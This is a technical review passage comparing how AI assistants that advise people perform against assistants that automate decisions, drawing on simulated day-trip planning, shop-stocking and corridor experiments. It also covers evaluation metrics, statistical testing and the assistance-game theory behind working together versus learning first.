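Zhu and colleagues tested an oracle assistant in a task where a corridor splits into four branches. The person wants to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant has five chances to propose a new position, which the person accepts or rejects. The oracle is given the person's target branch, how hard they find it to judge large changes, and how consistently they choose. Reaching the right end scores 9.5, which an automaton could get by moving there itself. The oracle averaged 9.41 and got the person there in 99% of episodes, so needing the person's agreement lowered the score very little.

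Performance drops much more when people ignore advice. In Dieckow and Murena's model, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the person accepts a suggestion, an oracle assistant that plans perfectly does as well as perfect oracle automation at $\alpha = 1$ and no better than the person alone at $\alpha = 0$. Their learning assistant matched an oracle assistant when $\alpha$ was 0.3 or less, so it lost little by having to learn about the person. The pair may still have scored far below the best possible, because the oracle assistant was also working with someone who accepted at most 30% of suggestions.

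"Full autonomy" can also mean that the robot chooses the goal itself. Javdani and colleagues tested a robot arm that spears food from a plate holding three bites. In their autonomous condition, the robot chose a bite and ignored what the person wanted. Participants named the bite they wanted before each trial only under the other methods, so success under full autonomy measures only how well the robot handles a fork. Oracle automation, by contrast, pursues the person's true goal, and automation with $N = 0$ pursues its best guess at that goal.

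### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Oracle automation and the person alone | The value of better planning, since both use the true reward |
| Oracle automation and automation with $N = 0$ | The value of knowing this person's reward, since the planner is the same |
| IRL automation after $N$ steps and with $N = 0$ | Whether watching the person is worth what it costs |
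| Preference learning and IRL automation with the same $N$ | Whether answers are better evidence than watched choices |
| Advice with automation and partial automation | The value of giving the person a suggestion when they act |
| Advice with automation and advice only | The value of letting the assistant act directly |

The searches differ in depth and number of simulations, so none of these comparisons is perfectly controlled. The comparison between oracle automation and automation with $N = 0$ comes closest.

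### Discounting over 50 days

De Peuter and Kaski score the stock task by discounted cumulative reward over 50 days. They list a discount factor of 0.99 for planning and don't give a separate one for scoring. If scoring uses the same factor, the last day's reward counts $0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$ times as much as the first's.

The weights of all 50 days add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{49} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 39.5$$

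The first ten days make up 24% of this total and the last ten make up 16%. If one method earns an extra 1 per day during the first ten days and another earns an extra 1 per day during the last ten, the first method scores about 3.2 points higher, though they would tie without discounting.

The metric therefore slightly favours methods that do well from the start over those that improve as they learn. The effect would be much stronger with a factor of 0.95, because the last day would then count only 0.08 times as much as the first, and the first 20 days would carry about 70% of the weight.

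Dividing a return by 39.5 gives a weighted average per day, which is easier to interpret. A difference of 10 points between two methods is about 0.25 per day, or a quarter of the profit on one item of the best product.

### When the return is just the final quality

On the trip, the reward for each step is the change in the plan's value $f$. Without discounting, the sum collapses:

$$\big(f(s_1) - f(s_0)\big) + \big(f(s_2) - f(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(f(s_T) - f(s_{T-1})\big) = f(s_T) - f(s_0)$$

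Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the final quality minus the starting quality. The plan starts empty, with a value of zero, so the return is the value of the finished plan. De Peuter and Kaski divide the enjoyed minutes by the 720 minutes in the day, so the plan with 160 enjoyed minutes from the earlier example scores 0.22.

This means detours don't affect the score. If the person adds a garden worth 30 minutes and later drops it, the rewards are 30 and −30, which cancel out. For the same reason, IRL automation can clear the person's plan without losing points.

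With discounting, the same rewards measure something different. Over an endless episode they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} f(s_t) \; - \; f(s_0)$$

The first term on the right is a weighted average of the plan's quality over time, with more weight on early versions. This weighting would suit a shop window, which people look at while it changes, better than a trip, which people take after planning it. The trip planners use a discount when they search (0.95 for the advising assistant and 0.99 for the automatons), but it affects only how they choose, not how they are scored.

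### Reward for a given amount of effort

A finished plan can be good because the method helped or because the person did a lot of work. De Peuter and Kaski therefore also plot reward against the number of *interactions*, defined as actions the person takes or questions the person answers. When the assistant changes the plan itself, they credit the change to the person's most recent action. A method that can change the plan itself may score above zero before the person has done anything.

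Counting this way puts advice at a disadvantage early on. If a good plan contains 15 sights, an advised person needs at least 15 interactions to build it, while an automaton needs none. The disadvantage is larger in the stock task. After 20 interactions, an advised owner has run the shop for 20 days, which carry 46% of the total weight at a discount factor of 0.99. An automaton that takes over after 20 days gets credit for all 50 days.

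Rankings by total reward and by reward at a fixed effort can therefore disagree. Suppose an automaton earns 160 points with no interactions, and an advised person earns 185 with 50. The advised person ranks higher on total reward, but the automaton ranks higher if the person will act only ten times. Advice earns 25 more points for 50 interactions, so it is worth having if the person's effort is worth less than 0.5 points per interaction. Dividing reward by interactions wouldn't settle which is better, because any method that earned reward without consulting the person would have an infinite score.

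The count also gives every interaction the same weight, however tiring it is. Adding one sight to a plan counts the same as comparing two complete trips, although the comparison could easily take longer. Considering a suggestion before acting adds nothing to the count.

For the trip, De Peuter and Kaski also plot reward against the number of changes to the plan, whoever makes them. In that plot, the two learn-first automatons start with evidence from 30 interactions that are not counted, while the advising assistant has to learn as changes are being counted. De Peuter and Kaski point out that this gives the automatons an unfair advantage, which makes the plot useful mainly as a hard test for advice.

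### Regret and the gap closed

*Regret* is the reward lost relative to an ideal, and it can vary greatly with the choice of ideal. If the ideal is oracle automation, regret is the oracle's return minus the method's return. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead uses the best pair of fixed policies, chosen in hindsight, that the human and the assistant could have followed. The assistant in that pair still sees only the human's actions.

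Suppose a diner wants one of four dishes, each equally often, and can communicate only by pressing one of two buttons. The best pair of policies distinguishes two dishes and ignores the other two, so it succeeds half the time. An automaton that is told the dish succeeds every time. If a real pair succeeds 40% of the time, its regret per meal is 0.1 against the best pair and 0.6 against oracle automation. For computational reasons, the paper's guarantees use an even lower target, about 63% of what the best pair would earn. That target is 0.32 in this example, so the real pair exceeds it even though it fails 60% of the time.

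A more intuitive measure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{G_{\text{method}} - G_{\text{alone}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{alone}}}$$

If the person alone earns 120, the oracle 190 and an assisted person 180, the assistant closes 60/70 of the gap, or 86%. A score of zero means the assistant didn't help, and a negative score means it did harm. The score can exceed 100% if the measured oracle plans poorly, or by chance.

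The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the unassisted person and the oracle is small. Suppose the person alone earns 180, the assisted person 184 and the oracle 188, so the assistant closes 50% of the gap. If the oracle's score were 4 points lower, the result would be 100%, and if it were 4 points higher, 33%. Simulations with only 20 runs can easily be off by that much. Averaging the returns first and then calculating one ratio is safer than averaging the ratios from separate runs, because the gap in some runs may be close to zero.

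The result also depends on the baseline. In the corridor task, Zhu and colleagues' planner reached an average final value of 5.62, compared with 9.41 for the oracle assistant. A person who rejects every proposal gets no help and stays at the start, which is worth 0. Random proposals averaged 3.51. The planner therefore closes 60% of the gap between no help and the oracle, but 36% of the gap between random proposals and the oracle.

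### Why overlapping error bars can hide a difference

De Peuter and Kaski ran the trip task 75 times and the stock task 20 times. In each run they drew a new simulated person and a new set of sights or demands, then applied every method once to the same person and problem. They can therefore compare methods within each run, which is much more precise than comparing averages.

Here are six invented runs of a stock task:

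| Run | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 127 | 3 |
| 2 | 155 | 151 | 4 |
| 3 | 180 | 175 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 194 | 6 |
| 5 | 220 | 213 | 7 |
| 6 | 245 | 237 | 8 |
| Mean ± standard error | 188 ± 17 | 183 ± 16 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |

The averages look indistinguishable, because some shops sell profitable products and others don't, and this affects both methods equally. Yet A beats B in every run. Subtracting the scores removes the variation between shops:

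$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is large when both methods do well in the same runs, so the differences vary much less than the scores do.

De Peuter and Kaski use the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The chance that all six would have the same sign would then be 2 in 64, or about 3%, which is below their 5% threshold.

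A significant result shows that a difference is consistent, but the difference may be too small to matter. If two methods are compared at many points along a curve, such as after each of 30 interactions, about one test in twenty would come out significant even if the methods were equally good throughout. A lead that lasts from some point onward is more convincing than an isolated one, although neighbouring points share most of their data.

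Experiments with real people can't match conditions as exactly as simulations can. People get better at steering a robot arm with practice, whereas a simulated planner can start the same trip six times without remembering any of them. Javdani and colleagues had every participant use every method, in varying order so that practice wouldn't always favour the same one. Comparing each participant's results across the methods removes the differences between skilled and unskilled users, but some of the effect of practice remains as noise.

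### What the return leaves out

With real people, experimenters usually have no reward function from which to calculate a return. In their feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues instead measured whether the person got the bite they wanted, how long it took, how far they moved the joystick, and how often they had to change its mode. The joystick controls only two of the arm's six movements at a time, and people had to keep pressing a button to reach the others, so a method could bring the fork to the right bite every time and still be exhausting to use.

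The day-trip score doesn't count time spent waiting for suggestions. It is the same whether each suggestion arrives in a second or after the 20 minutes of processor time that the search needs. The reward function could include a penalty for delay or effort, but the designer would have to decide how many minutes of waiting offset an hour at the castle.

The return also doesn't measure whether people feel in control. Javdani and colleagues surveyed participants about this, and in their grasping experiment, participants felt less in control with the faster system.

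An average return can also hide rare disasters or be dominated by them. In the corridor task, the end of a wrong branch is worth −10.5. One of Zhu and colleagues' simpler assistants looked a single step ahead and assumed that everyone finds large changes equally hard to judge. It got people to the right end in 20% of episodes, about twice as often as random proposals did, but its average final value was 1.90, compared with 3.51 for random proposals. Neither the success rate nor the average value measures how often people ended up somewhere terrible. Reporting the full distribution of outcomes, or at least the average of the worst tenth, would give a better picture of that risk.

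Decisions about which trials to count can also hide failures. In the grasping experiment, if someone knocked an object over or closed the hand too early, Javdani and colleagues discarded the trial and had the person repeat it. This happened only twice with each system, so it can't have changed the comparison much. For a system that failed more often, average times calculated this way would still cover only the successful attempts.

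## Which method did best in the direct comparison?

The advice-only method earned the highest return in the stock task, within about 1% of the oracle's. In the day-trip task, advice with automation was the first method to outperform the baselines, after 8 interactions, and the advice-only method did so after 18. Both results come from simulations De Peuter and Kaski published in 2023, in which both the person and the assistant were software.

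### Fifty days of running a shop

De Peuter and Kaski tested every method on the same 20 simulated shops, each with three products to manage for 50 days.

| Method | Return (mean ± standard error) | Weighted average per day | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 ± 11.7 | 3.13 | 0% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 ± 8.7 | 4.13 | 62% |
| IRL automation, switching after 10 days | 165.6 ± 9.0 | 4.19 | 66% |
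| Advice with automation | 175.0 ± 8.3 | 4.43 | 80% |
| Advice only | 185.5 ± 8.5 | 4.70 | 97% |
| Oracle automation | 187.6 ± 7.6 | 4.75 | 100% |

The daily averages are the returns divided by 39.5, the total weight of the 50 days. The gap between the unassisted owner and the oracle is 63.9 points, and advice only covers 61.8 of them.

Although the standard errors overlap, the advice-only method did significantly better at the 5% level than every method except the oracle in the paired test. De Peuter and Kaski don't report whether the 2.1-point gap between the advice-only method and the oracle is statistically significant.

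Scores vary more from shop to shop when the owner works alone. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 52 points for unassisted owners, 38 for advised owners and 34 for the oracle. Advice probably helps most where the owner plans worst, which would raise the lowest scores.

Partial automation never handed back a decision in this task, so it scored 163.1 without learning anything about this particular owner. That score closes 62% of the gap, so most of the available improvement comes from competent planning for an average owner. Only the remaining 24.5 points depend on knowing this owner's profits and costs. The advice-only method captured 22.4 of them (91%), advice with automation captured 49%, and the best version of IRL automation captured 10%. The methods differ much more on this measure than in their returns.

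The 97% figure is relative to an oracle that plans only four days ahead. If a perfect planner could earn 10 points more than that oracle, the advice-only method would close 84% of the gap, but the ranking of the methods would stay the same.

### When the owner's time is scarce

The ranking changes if the owner wants to make only a few decisions. De Peuter and Kaski found that, for low levels of effort, it was best to automate from the prior without involving the owner. From 19 interactions onward, advice with automation was significantly better than every other method. At 50 interactions, advice without automation overtook it.

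Much of this pattern comes from how interactions are counted. After 19 interactions, an owner who only gets advice has earned roughly 82 of the eventual 185.5 points, while automation based on the prior has already been credited with a whole episode.

Advice with automation needs fewer decisions from the owner because the assistant handles some days itself. To beat automation from the prior after 19 interactions, advice with automation must have earned more than about 163 of its 175 points by then. At a steady rate, that takes about 46 days. This rough calculation suggests that the assistant was making more than half of the decisions.

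The advice-only method earns 22.4 points more than partial automation but requires the owner to make 50 decisions, a gain of about 0.45 points per decision. That is a little under half the profit on one item of the best product. An owner who would give up more than that to avoid a decision would be better off letting the machine run the shop, even though it has no information about them.

### Why did an assistant with more powers earn less?

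Advice with automation scored 10.5 points less than the advice-only method, even though it can do everything that method can and can also act directly. If it planned perfectly with correct beliefs, the extra option could never lower its expected return, because it could choose not to act directly. De Peuter and Kaski don't explain the lower score, but several features of their setup could have produced it.

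One is the size of the search, since an assistant that can either recommend or carry out each of the 84 daily production plans has 168 options. If the search spread its 500,000 simulations evenly, each option would get about 3,000 instead of 6,000, and the estimates would be noisier.

The short horizon also favours acting over giving advice. What the assistant learns from an owner's decision is useful for the rest of the 50 days, but the search counts only the benefit within four days, so it undervalues advice as a source of information.

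Overconfidence could do the most damage. Suppose the assistant's plan will earn 1 point more than the owner's plan if the assistant is right about the storage costs, and 1 point less if it is wrong. The owner judges advice correctly 95% of the time. If the assistant estimates that it is 97% likely to be right, its expected gain is 0.94 points from acting and 0.92 from advising, so it acts. If it is really right only 80% of the time, acting gains 0.60 points on average, while advising would have gained 0.75. An assistant that can only advise cannot make this mistake.

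The published results don't distinguish between these causes. A deeper search would reduce the first two problems but not the third, which comes from the assistant's beliefs.

### Why partial automation never consulted the owner

Partial automation could have handed control back to the owner on any day but never did, and its beliefs about the owner were as vague on the last day as on the first. The scores in the table suggest why it kept control.

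An unassisted owner earns about 3.13 points a day and the machine earns 4.13, so handing control back to the owner for a day loses about 1 point. Perfect knowledge of the owner's reward would raise the machine's earnings to the oracle's 4.75, a gain of 0.62 a day. The search looks four days ahead, so it counts this gain on at most three later days, or about 1.8 points in total. To make up for the lost point, a single observed decision would have to provide more than half the value of perfect knowledge, which it can't do.

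Over the remaining 49 days, perfect knowledge is worth about 24 points, so a decision that supplied just over 4% of that value would make up for the points it lost. These figures are averages, and the first few observations may be worth more than later ones, but they make the short search a likely reason that partial automation didn't score higher. It might have done better with a longer horizon, so its score of 163.1 is a poor guide to what handing back control can achieve.

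Advice lets the shop avoid most of this loss. The owner still makes a decision that the assistant can learn from, but can first compare their own plan with a good one.

### The day trip

In De Peuter and Kaski's 75 runs of the trip task, about half of the simulated planners had the anchoring bias and ignored sights more than 500 metres from their route. Advice alone produced significantly better plans than all the baselines from 18 interactions onward, and advice with automation did so from 8 onward.

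Those thresholds are approximate because the automatons that learn first were scored only after every fifth interaction, not after exactly 8 or 18.

The advice-only method starts slowly because the plan gains at most one sight per interaction. People accepted a growing share of suggestions over the first five interactions, as the assistant's estimates of them improved. The share held steady until the tenth interaction and then fell sharply, even though the estimates had stopped changing, which shows roughly when the plans filled up.

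To check whether the advice had become worse, De Peuter and Kaski tested random suggestions at the same points in the same trips. Acceptance of these also dropped between 10 and 15 interactions. The plans were filling up, so few additions of any kind would still improve them. The advice-only method therefore took the lead soon after it had produced a nearly complete trip.

The assistant's power to act directly helped in two ways. First, it added sights itself before making any recommendations, which saved the person some work and lengthened the route. A longer route passes within 500 metres of more sights, so people with the anchoring bias accepted significantly more of the first recommendations. Second, the assistant could add a good sight without asking if the bias still ruled it out.

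A second version of the experiment removed the anchoring bias from every planner and told the assistant so. In 50 runs, the assistant that only gave advice was ahead of all the baselines after 9 interactions instead of 18. Its plans then contained at most nine or ten sights, but they were already better than the automatons' complete plans. Letting the assistant also act directly brought no significant gain. In the trip experiment, direct action therefore seems to have been valuable mainly because it got around the anchoring bias, which made people refuse good advice.

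In Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity* (2023), De Peuter estimated that assistance saves about a third of the designer's effort in this task, counting decisions and iterations. The article limits the findings to "simple simulated cases". It describes the task as planning a day in Paris with a visit to the Eiffel Tower, but the simulated sights were random points around an artificial centre, with random topics and prices.

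### Was the lead due to better inference?

The advising assistant ended the trips with less uncertainty about the person than the automatons, and it estimated the person's reward more accurately. De Peuter and Kaski thought these differences were too small to explain why it did better. They gave more weight to the person's ability to reject the assistant's bad suggestions, which they couldn't do with an automaton's bad changes.

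The plot of reward against changes to the plan supports them. The IRL automaton had a head start of 30 uncounted interactions and led at first, but both forms of advice overtook it after about ten changes. The advising assistant still had to learn about the person, so it could hardly have won by starting with more information.

This evidence is indirect, though, because no condition gave the automaton the advising assistant's beliefs or forced people to accept every suggestion. Either condition would have separated the effect of better inference from the effect of people refusing suggestions.

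In the stock task, a rough calculation also suggests that IRL automation lost more points to its unaided start than to imperfect inference. At their usual daily rates, an unassisted owner earns 29.9 points in the ten days before the automation takes over and the oracle earns 45.4, a difference of 15.5. If the automaton knew the reward perfectly from the eleventh day, it would finish with about 172 points. It actually scored 165.6, so imperfect inference and everything else that went wrong after the switch account for about 6.5 points.

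Those figures assume steady earnings and ignore any stock the owner leaves behind, but advice alone scored 185.5, so the margin is wide enough to allow for some error. Better inference alone would not have let an automaton catch up after watching for ten days. It would have needed to take over sooner. With perfect knowledge after five days, the same calculation gives about 180, but De Peuter and Kaski tested no switching point between 0 and 10 days.

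### What if the assistant assumes a habit instead of inferring it?

De Peuter and Kaski also tested versions of the advice-only method that set the bias in advance. In the stock task, that bias is the owner's optimism or pessimism about demand.

| What the assistant assumes about the owner | Return (mean ± standard error) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it infers the bias | 185.5 ± 8.5 | 97% |
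| Every owner overestimates by one standard deviation | 179.9 ± 8.8 | 88% |
| No owner is biased | 175.5 ± 9.4 | 81% |
| Every owner underestimates by one standard deviation | 173.3 ± 9.2 | 78% |

Inferring the owner's bias was significantly better than any of the fixed assumptions about it. De Peuter and Kaski call the advantage small, which seems right, since it is between 5.6 and 12.2 points, or 9% to 20% of the advice-only assistant's gain over the unassisted owner. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on knowing the bias. All three assistants with wrong assumptions still had higher averages than IRL automation, which does infer the bias.

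The assumptions were often badly wrong. The simulated owners' biases came from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1.5, cut off at 3 in either direction. About half of the owners therefore misjudged demand by more than one standard deviation, and an assistant that assumed no bias was wrong about all of them. There is no obvious reason why assuming optimism worked better than assuming pessimism, since both kinds of owner were equally common, and with 20 runs the difference may be noise.

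An assistant that wrongly assumes owners are unbiased earns 175.5, almost exactly the same as advice with automation, which infers the bias correctly but can act on its own. In this task, being able to act therefore lowered earnings about as much as ignoring the owner's bias.

In the trip-planning task, the alternatives to inferring whether a person has the anchoring bias were to assume that nobody has it or that everybody does. Both assumptions did significantly worse than inference after 11 interactions. Before that, the assumption made no difference, because a nearby sight that suits the person is a good suggestion whether or not they have the bias. The bias matters once the good nearby sights are in the plan and the assistant has to decide whether to suggest a distant one.

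### How much weight can the results bear?

The biggest weakness is that the simulated people match the assistant's assumptions. De Peuter and Kaski generated them from the same human model that the assistant uses to interpret them, and drew their tastes and habits from the distributions that serve as the assistant's prior. A real planner might become less receptive after several bad suggestions, or accept one out of politeness. The simulated planner does neither, because its policy never changes and it evaluates every suggestion by the same formula.

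The automatons that learn by watching use the same model of the person, so they also benefit from its match with the person's behavior. The match matters more for advice, because an advising assistant also uses the model to predict how the person will respond to its suggestions. If real people are worse at rejecting bad suggestions than the model assumes, advice loses its main protection, but automation is unaffected.

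In the trip experiment, the simulated people's consistency parameter $\beta_1$ ranged from 1 to 4, but the assistant was deliberately set to assume that it was 2 for everyone. De Peuter and Kaski report that this had no effect on the quality of the help. Together with the fixed-bias tests, this result shows that the advice can still help when one parameter of the human model is wrong. They acknowledge that they didn't test a human model with the wrong structure, and that nobody is likely to build a perfect model of real people.

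The assistant's beliefs about the reward were less well matched, because its particle filter could not add new hypothetical people to those it started with. Every method had this problem, but it probably hurt the automatons more, since nobody could refuse their mistakes. Part of the lead on the trip may therefore come from a crude approximation that a better particle filter would fix. This objection is weaker in the stock task, where the reward depends on only five numbers.

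Other choices favoured the baselines. IRL automation was given the best switching point in hindsight and still finished 20 points behind advice only. The automatons that learn first also ran more simulations per decision than the advising assistant, and on the trip they searched one step further ahead. On their own, these choices would make the lead of advice look smaller than it is.

The ranking deserves more confidence than any of the percentages. Twenty runs is a small sample for the stock task, but the paired test uses them efficiently, and a 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the published table gives the spread of each method's scores but not of the differences between methods, so the 97% can't be given a reliable error bar.

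For most of the trip task, advice with automation did better than advice alone, but it did worse over a full episode of the stock task. The tasks differ in whether early mistakes are penalized, in the kind of bias, and in how many decisions the person must make, so we can't tell from two tasks which of these differences is responsible.

### Later work by the same researchers

De Peuter and Kaski released their code, so anyone can rerun the simulations. The group's later papers address weaknesses in the human model instead of repeating the comparison.

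One weakness is the softmax rule itself, under which the odds of choosing the castle over the market stay the same whatever else is on offer. Real choices often depend on the other options. For example, a second castle that is slightly worse and more expensive can make the first look like a bargain. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues pointed out in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024) that methods for learning preferences have relied on simple choice models because the cognitive science models that capture such effects are too hard to compute with. The 2023 comparison used a simple model like this for both the advised person and the person who answers questions about pairs of trips.

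Another weakness is that the size of a suggested change doesn't affect how reliably the simulated people judge it. In the stock task, a suggestion sets the production of three products at once, but the simulated owner judges a complete change of plan as reliably as a small adjustment if the difference in value is the same. Zhu and colleagues list this as an omission in the earlier assistant, and their 2026 assistant accounts for the difficulty of judging large changes.

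Their corridor experiment suggests this matters only in some conditions. When large changes were very hard to judge, their planner got 51.5% of simulated people to the right destination, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that made the same inferences but looked only one step ahead. The planner had no advantage when large changes were moderately hard to judge. They didn't test the 2023 assistant in the corridor, so the size of its disadvantage is unknown. Their simulated people also came from the assistant's own model again.

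Earlier, in 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested help for people who forget. A simulated person explores a maze, sees an object that marks the right exit, and may forget it before reaching the turn. The assistant can do nothing, give a reminder for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories mostly alone, remind moderately forgetful people just before the turn, and recommend the move to people who would forget a reminder immediately. The study extends the idea of adapting to a person's limits, but it doesn't test reward inference because the assistant already knows where the goal is.

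The closest outside test comes from Dieckow and Murena, though Murena had given feedback on the 2023 paper. In one experiment, they paired their suggestion-making assistant with someone who acted at random, which the assistant's model of people didn't cover. The assistant did about as well as a baseline that always suggests the best move for the task. This is somewhat reassuring about assistants whose model of the person is wrong, but the test is mild because random behaviour has no pattern for the assistant to misread. Their results don't confirm or contradict the 2023 ranking, because they worked in a small grid world and compared assistants with one another, not with an automaton that learns first and then takes over.

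## Why can working together beat learning first, and how near can it come to an oracle?

De Peuter and Kaski's simulations compared particular planners, each with a limited search. In theory, one can also study what the best possible planner would achieve, and there are two theoretical reasons why working together should do better than learning first. A person who knows the assistant is learning can choose actions that teach it, and an assistant that keeps learning while it acts can put off a question until the answer matters.

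### The assistance game

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. The game is a Markov decision process in which transitions depend on both players' actions. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \omega)$ depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^R$ and the reward parameters $\omega$, which are drawn from a known prior. The players see each other's actions at every step.

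A solution is a pair of policies, and the best pair has the highest expected return the two could achieve if they agreed on a plan before the person learned $\omega$. Games in which several players hold secrets are extremely hard to solve, because each policy can depend on the full history of a player's private observations. Here only the person has a secret, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and that the assistant can discard the history as long as it keeps its current probabilities for $\omega$.

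Learning first is a special case of this game in which the two players take turns during a learning phase and the assistant then works alone. Once the person stops acting, the assistant gets no more evidence, so the best it can do is maximise the expected reward under its current beliefs. If the person acted during the learning phase as they would with no assistant around, IRL is the right way to form those beliefs or, in game theory's terms, the assistant's *best response*.

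Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games, a person who knows the assistant is using IRL does better by acting differently than they would alone. So having the person act as if alone while the assistant uses IRL is not, in general, the best pair of policies.

### Paperclips and staples

Their example is a small office-supply business. The person values a paperclip at $\omega$ and a staple at $1-\omega$, and $\omega$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees the choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

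Working alone, the person makes two of whichever item they prefer, which is worth $2\max(\omega, 1-\omega)$, or 1.5 on average. A robot that ignores the person has to plan for the average $\omega$ of 0.5. At that value, 90 of one item are worth 45 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 50 of each and the average total rises to 51.5.

With IRL, the robot infers from two staples that $\omega$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of $\omega$ becomes 0.25, which makes 90 staples worth 67.5. The first two staples add 1.5, for a total of 69. By symmetry, the total is the same for paperclips.

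IRL serves people badly when they are nearly indifferent between the two items. At $\omega = 0.49$, the person slightly prefers staples, makes two, and gets 90 more from the robot, for a total value of $92 \times 0.51 = 46.9$. If they had made one of each item, their own output would have been worth 0.02 less, but the robot would have inferred that they valued both equally and made 50 of each, bringing the total to 51.

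Making one of each is the better choice when 51 exceeds both $92\omega$ and $92(1-\omega)$, which means $\omega$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. This range covers 11% of people. Someone acting as if alone would make one of each only if $\omega$ were exactly 0.5.

| Arrangement | Value of the person's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.50 | none | 1.50 |
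| Robot acts on the prior | 1.50 | 50.00 | 51.50 |
| Robot uses IRL, person acts as if alone | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| Best pair of policies | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Robot told the preference | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |

A robot that knows the person's preference earns 17.78 points more than one acting on the prior. Ordinary IRL achieves 17.5 points of that gain, and almost all of the remaining 0.28 comes from the person's willingness to signal. The best pair scores only 0.006 points less than the fully informed robot, mostly because signalling slightly reduces the person's own output.

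The robot can run the same IRL as before. When it sees one of each, it wrongly infers that $\omega$ is exactly 0.5, but it still picks the right production plan.

### Demonstrations that teach

Signalling adds so little in that example because the person's ordinary choice already reveals most of what the robot needs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a task where ordinary behaviour reveals less. For the first half of an episode, a simulated person steers a robot around a grid with good and bad areas. The robot then starts from a random place and steers itself. A person who acts as if alone drives straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. In one example with two good areas, a person who is trying to teach drives through both.

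Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's regret was significantly lower after the teaching demonstrations, both with 3 reward parameters and with 10. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the person was moderately consistent. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfect behaviour predicts the same best route for many different reward functions, so the person can't show it which one is true.

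The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running, but few real users would know this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will start to teach even without this knowledge, and they warn designers not to assume that users will give expert demonstrations.

Teaching can't explain the results of De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, however, because their simulated planners choose sights by their own tastes and habits and never consider what the assistant will infer. The advantage of advice in those experiments must come from something the assistant does.

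### A single policy that learns and acts

Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), compared two ways of building a system that doesn't know what people want. In reward learning, one component learns a reward function from human feedback and another then acts on it. In assistance, a single policy does both, so it can account for how its actions will affect what it learns.

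Their opening example is a robot that has to bake a pie while the person is busy and can't say which filling they want. The robot can make the pastry, which every pie needs, then ask about the filling once the person is free and finish the pie. A system that learns first can't follow this plan, because it would have to act before learning.

Learning first also means asking about situations that may never arise. Suppose 20 things could go wrong on a day trip, such as a queue at the castle or rain in the garden. Each has a 10% chance of happening, and the right response depends on the person. An assistant that asks about problems as they come up will ask two questions on average, while a system that has to finish learning before the trip must ask all 20 or guess.

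Waiting matters most for irreversible steps. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the person likes ships and is considering a non-refundable boat tour, worth 40 points to a ship-lover and −30 to anyone else. Buying now is worth $0.6 \times 40 - 0.4 \times 30 = 12$ points on average. If the morning's plan already includes a maritime museum, the assistant could wait and see how the person likes it. If their reaction matches their taste 90% of the time, buying only after a good reaction is worth $0.54 \times 40 - 0.04 \times 30 = 20.4$ points on average. Waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 8.4 points.

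As the museum visit shows, the assistant also has the advantage of learning from what the person does after it starts to act. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that designers usually collect demonstrations and rewards before training begins, when people know least about what information would help. In their experiments, two software agents moved around a grid collecting objects, and only one of them knew which kind was worth having. The pair earned more than the informed agent did alone. When the informed agent was penalised for moving, it could leave most of the collecting to its assistant, which learned even from seeing it stay where it was.

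In theory, the best single policy can't do worse than the best learn-first policy, because an assistant can choose any learn-first plan, such as watching for ten steps and then ignoring the person for good. The argument requires both systems to face the same person and have the same opportunities to watch and ask. Real planners also may not find the best policy, as the lower score of advice with automation in the stock task showed.

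### Could better questions rescue learning first?

A two-phase learner can choose which questions to ask. De Peuter and Kaski's preference-learning baseline picked the questions that most reduced its uncertainty about the person, but this can waste effort on tastes that would never affect the plan. For example, if every ship museum in town is too expensive, it doesn't matter whether the person likes ships.

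*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that avoids this waste. It works out which policies could still be the best, then asks only questions that help choose between them. In the paper's illustration, this method needs two questions, while methods that try to learn the whole reward function equally well need four. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) covers a more general case, in which a learner may be able to choose between demonstrations in different environments or from different kinds of demonstrator. The paper's rule is to take the option with the largest information gain in the worst case.

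This is a good reply to the complaint about irrelevant questions, and a baseline of this kind would have been a harder test for advice. But it doesn't help with the queue at the castle, because any of the problems might arise and so all 20 questions are relevant before the trip. Nor does it help if the person is away during the learning phase, or if the evidence appears only after the system acts. Designers could let the system ask more questions later, but then it would no longer be learning first.

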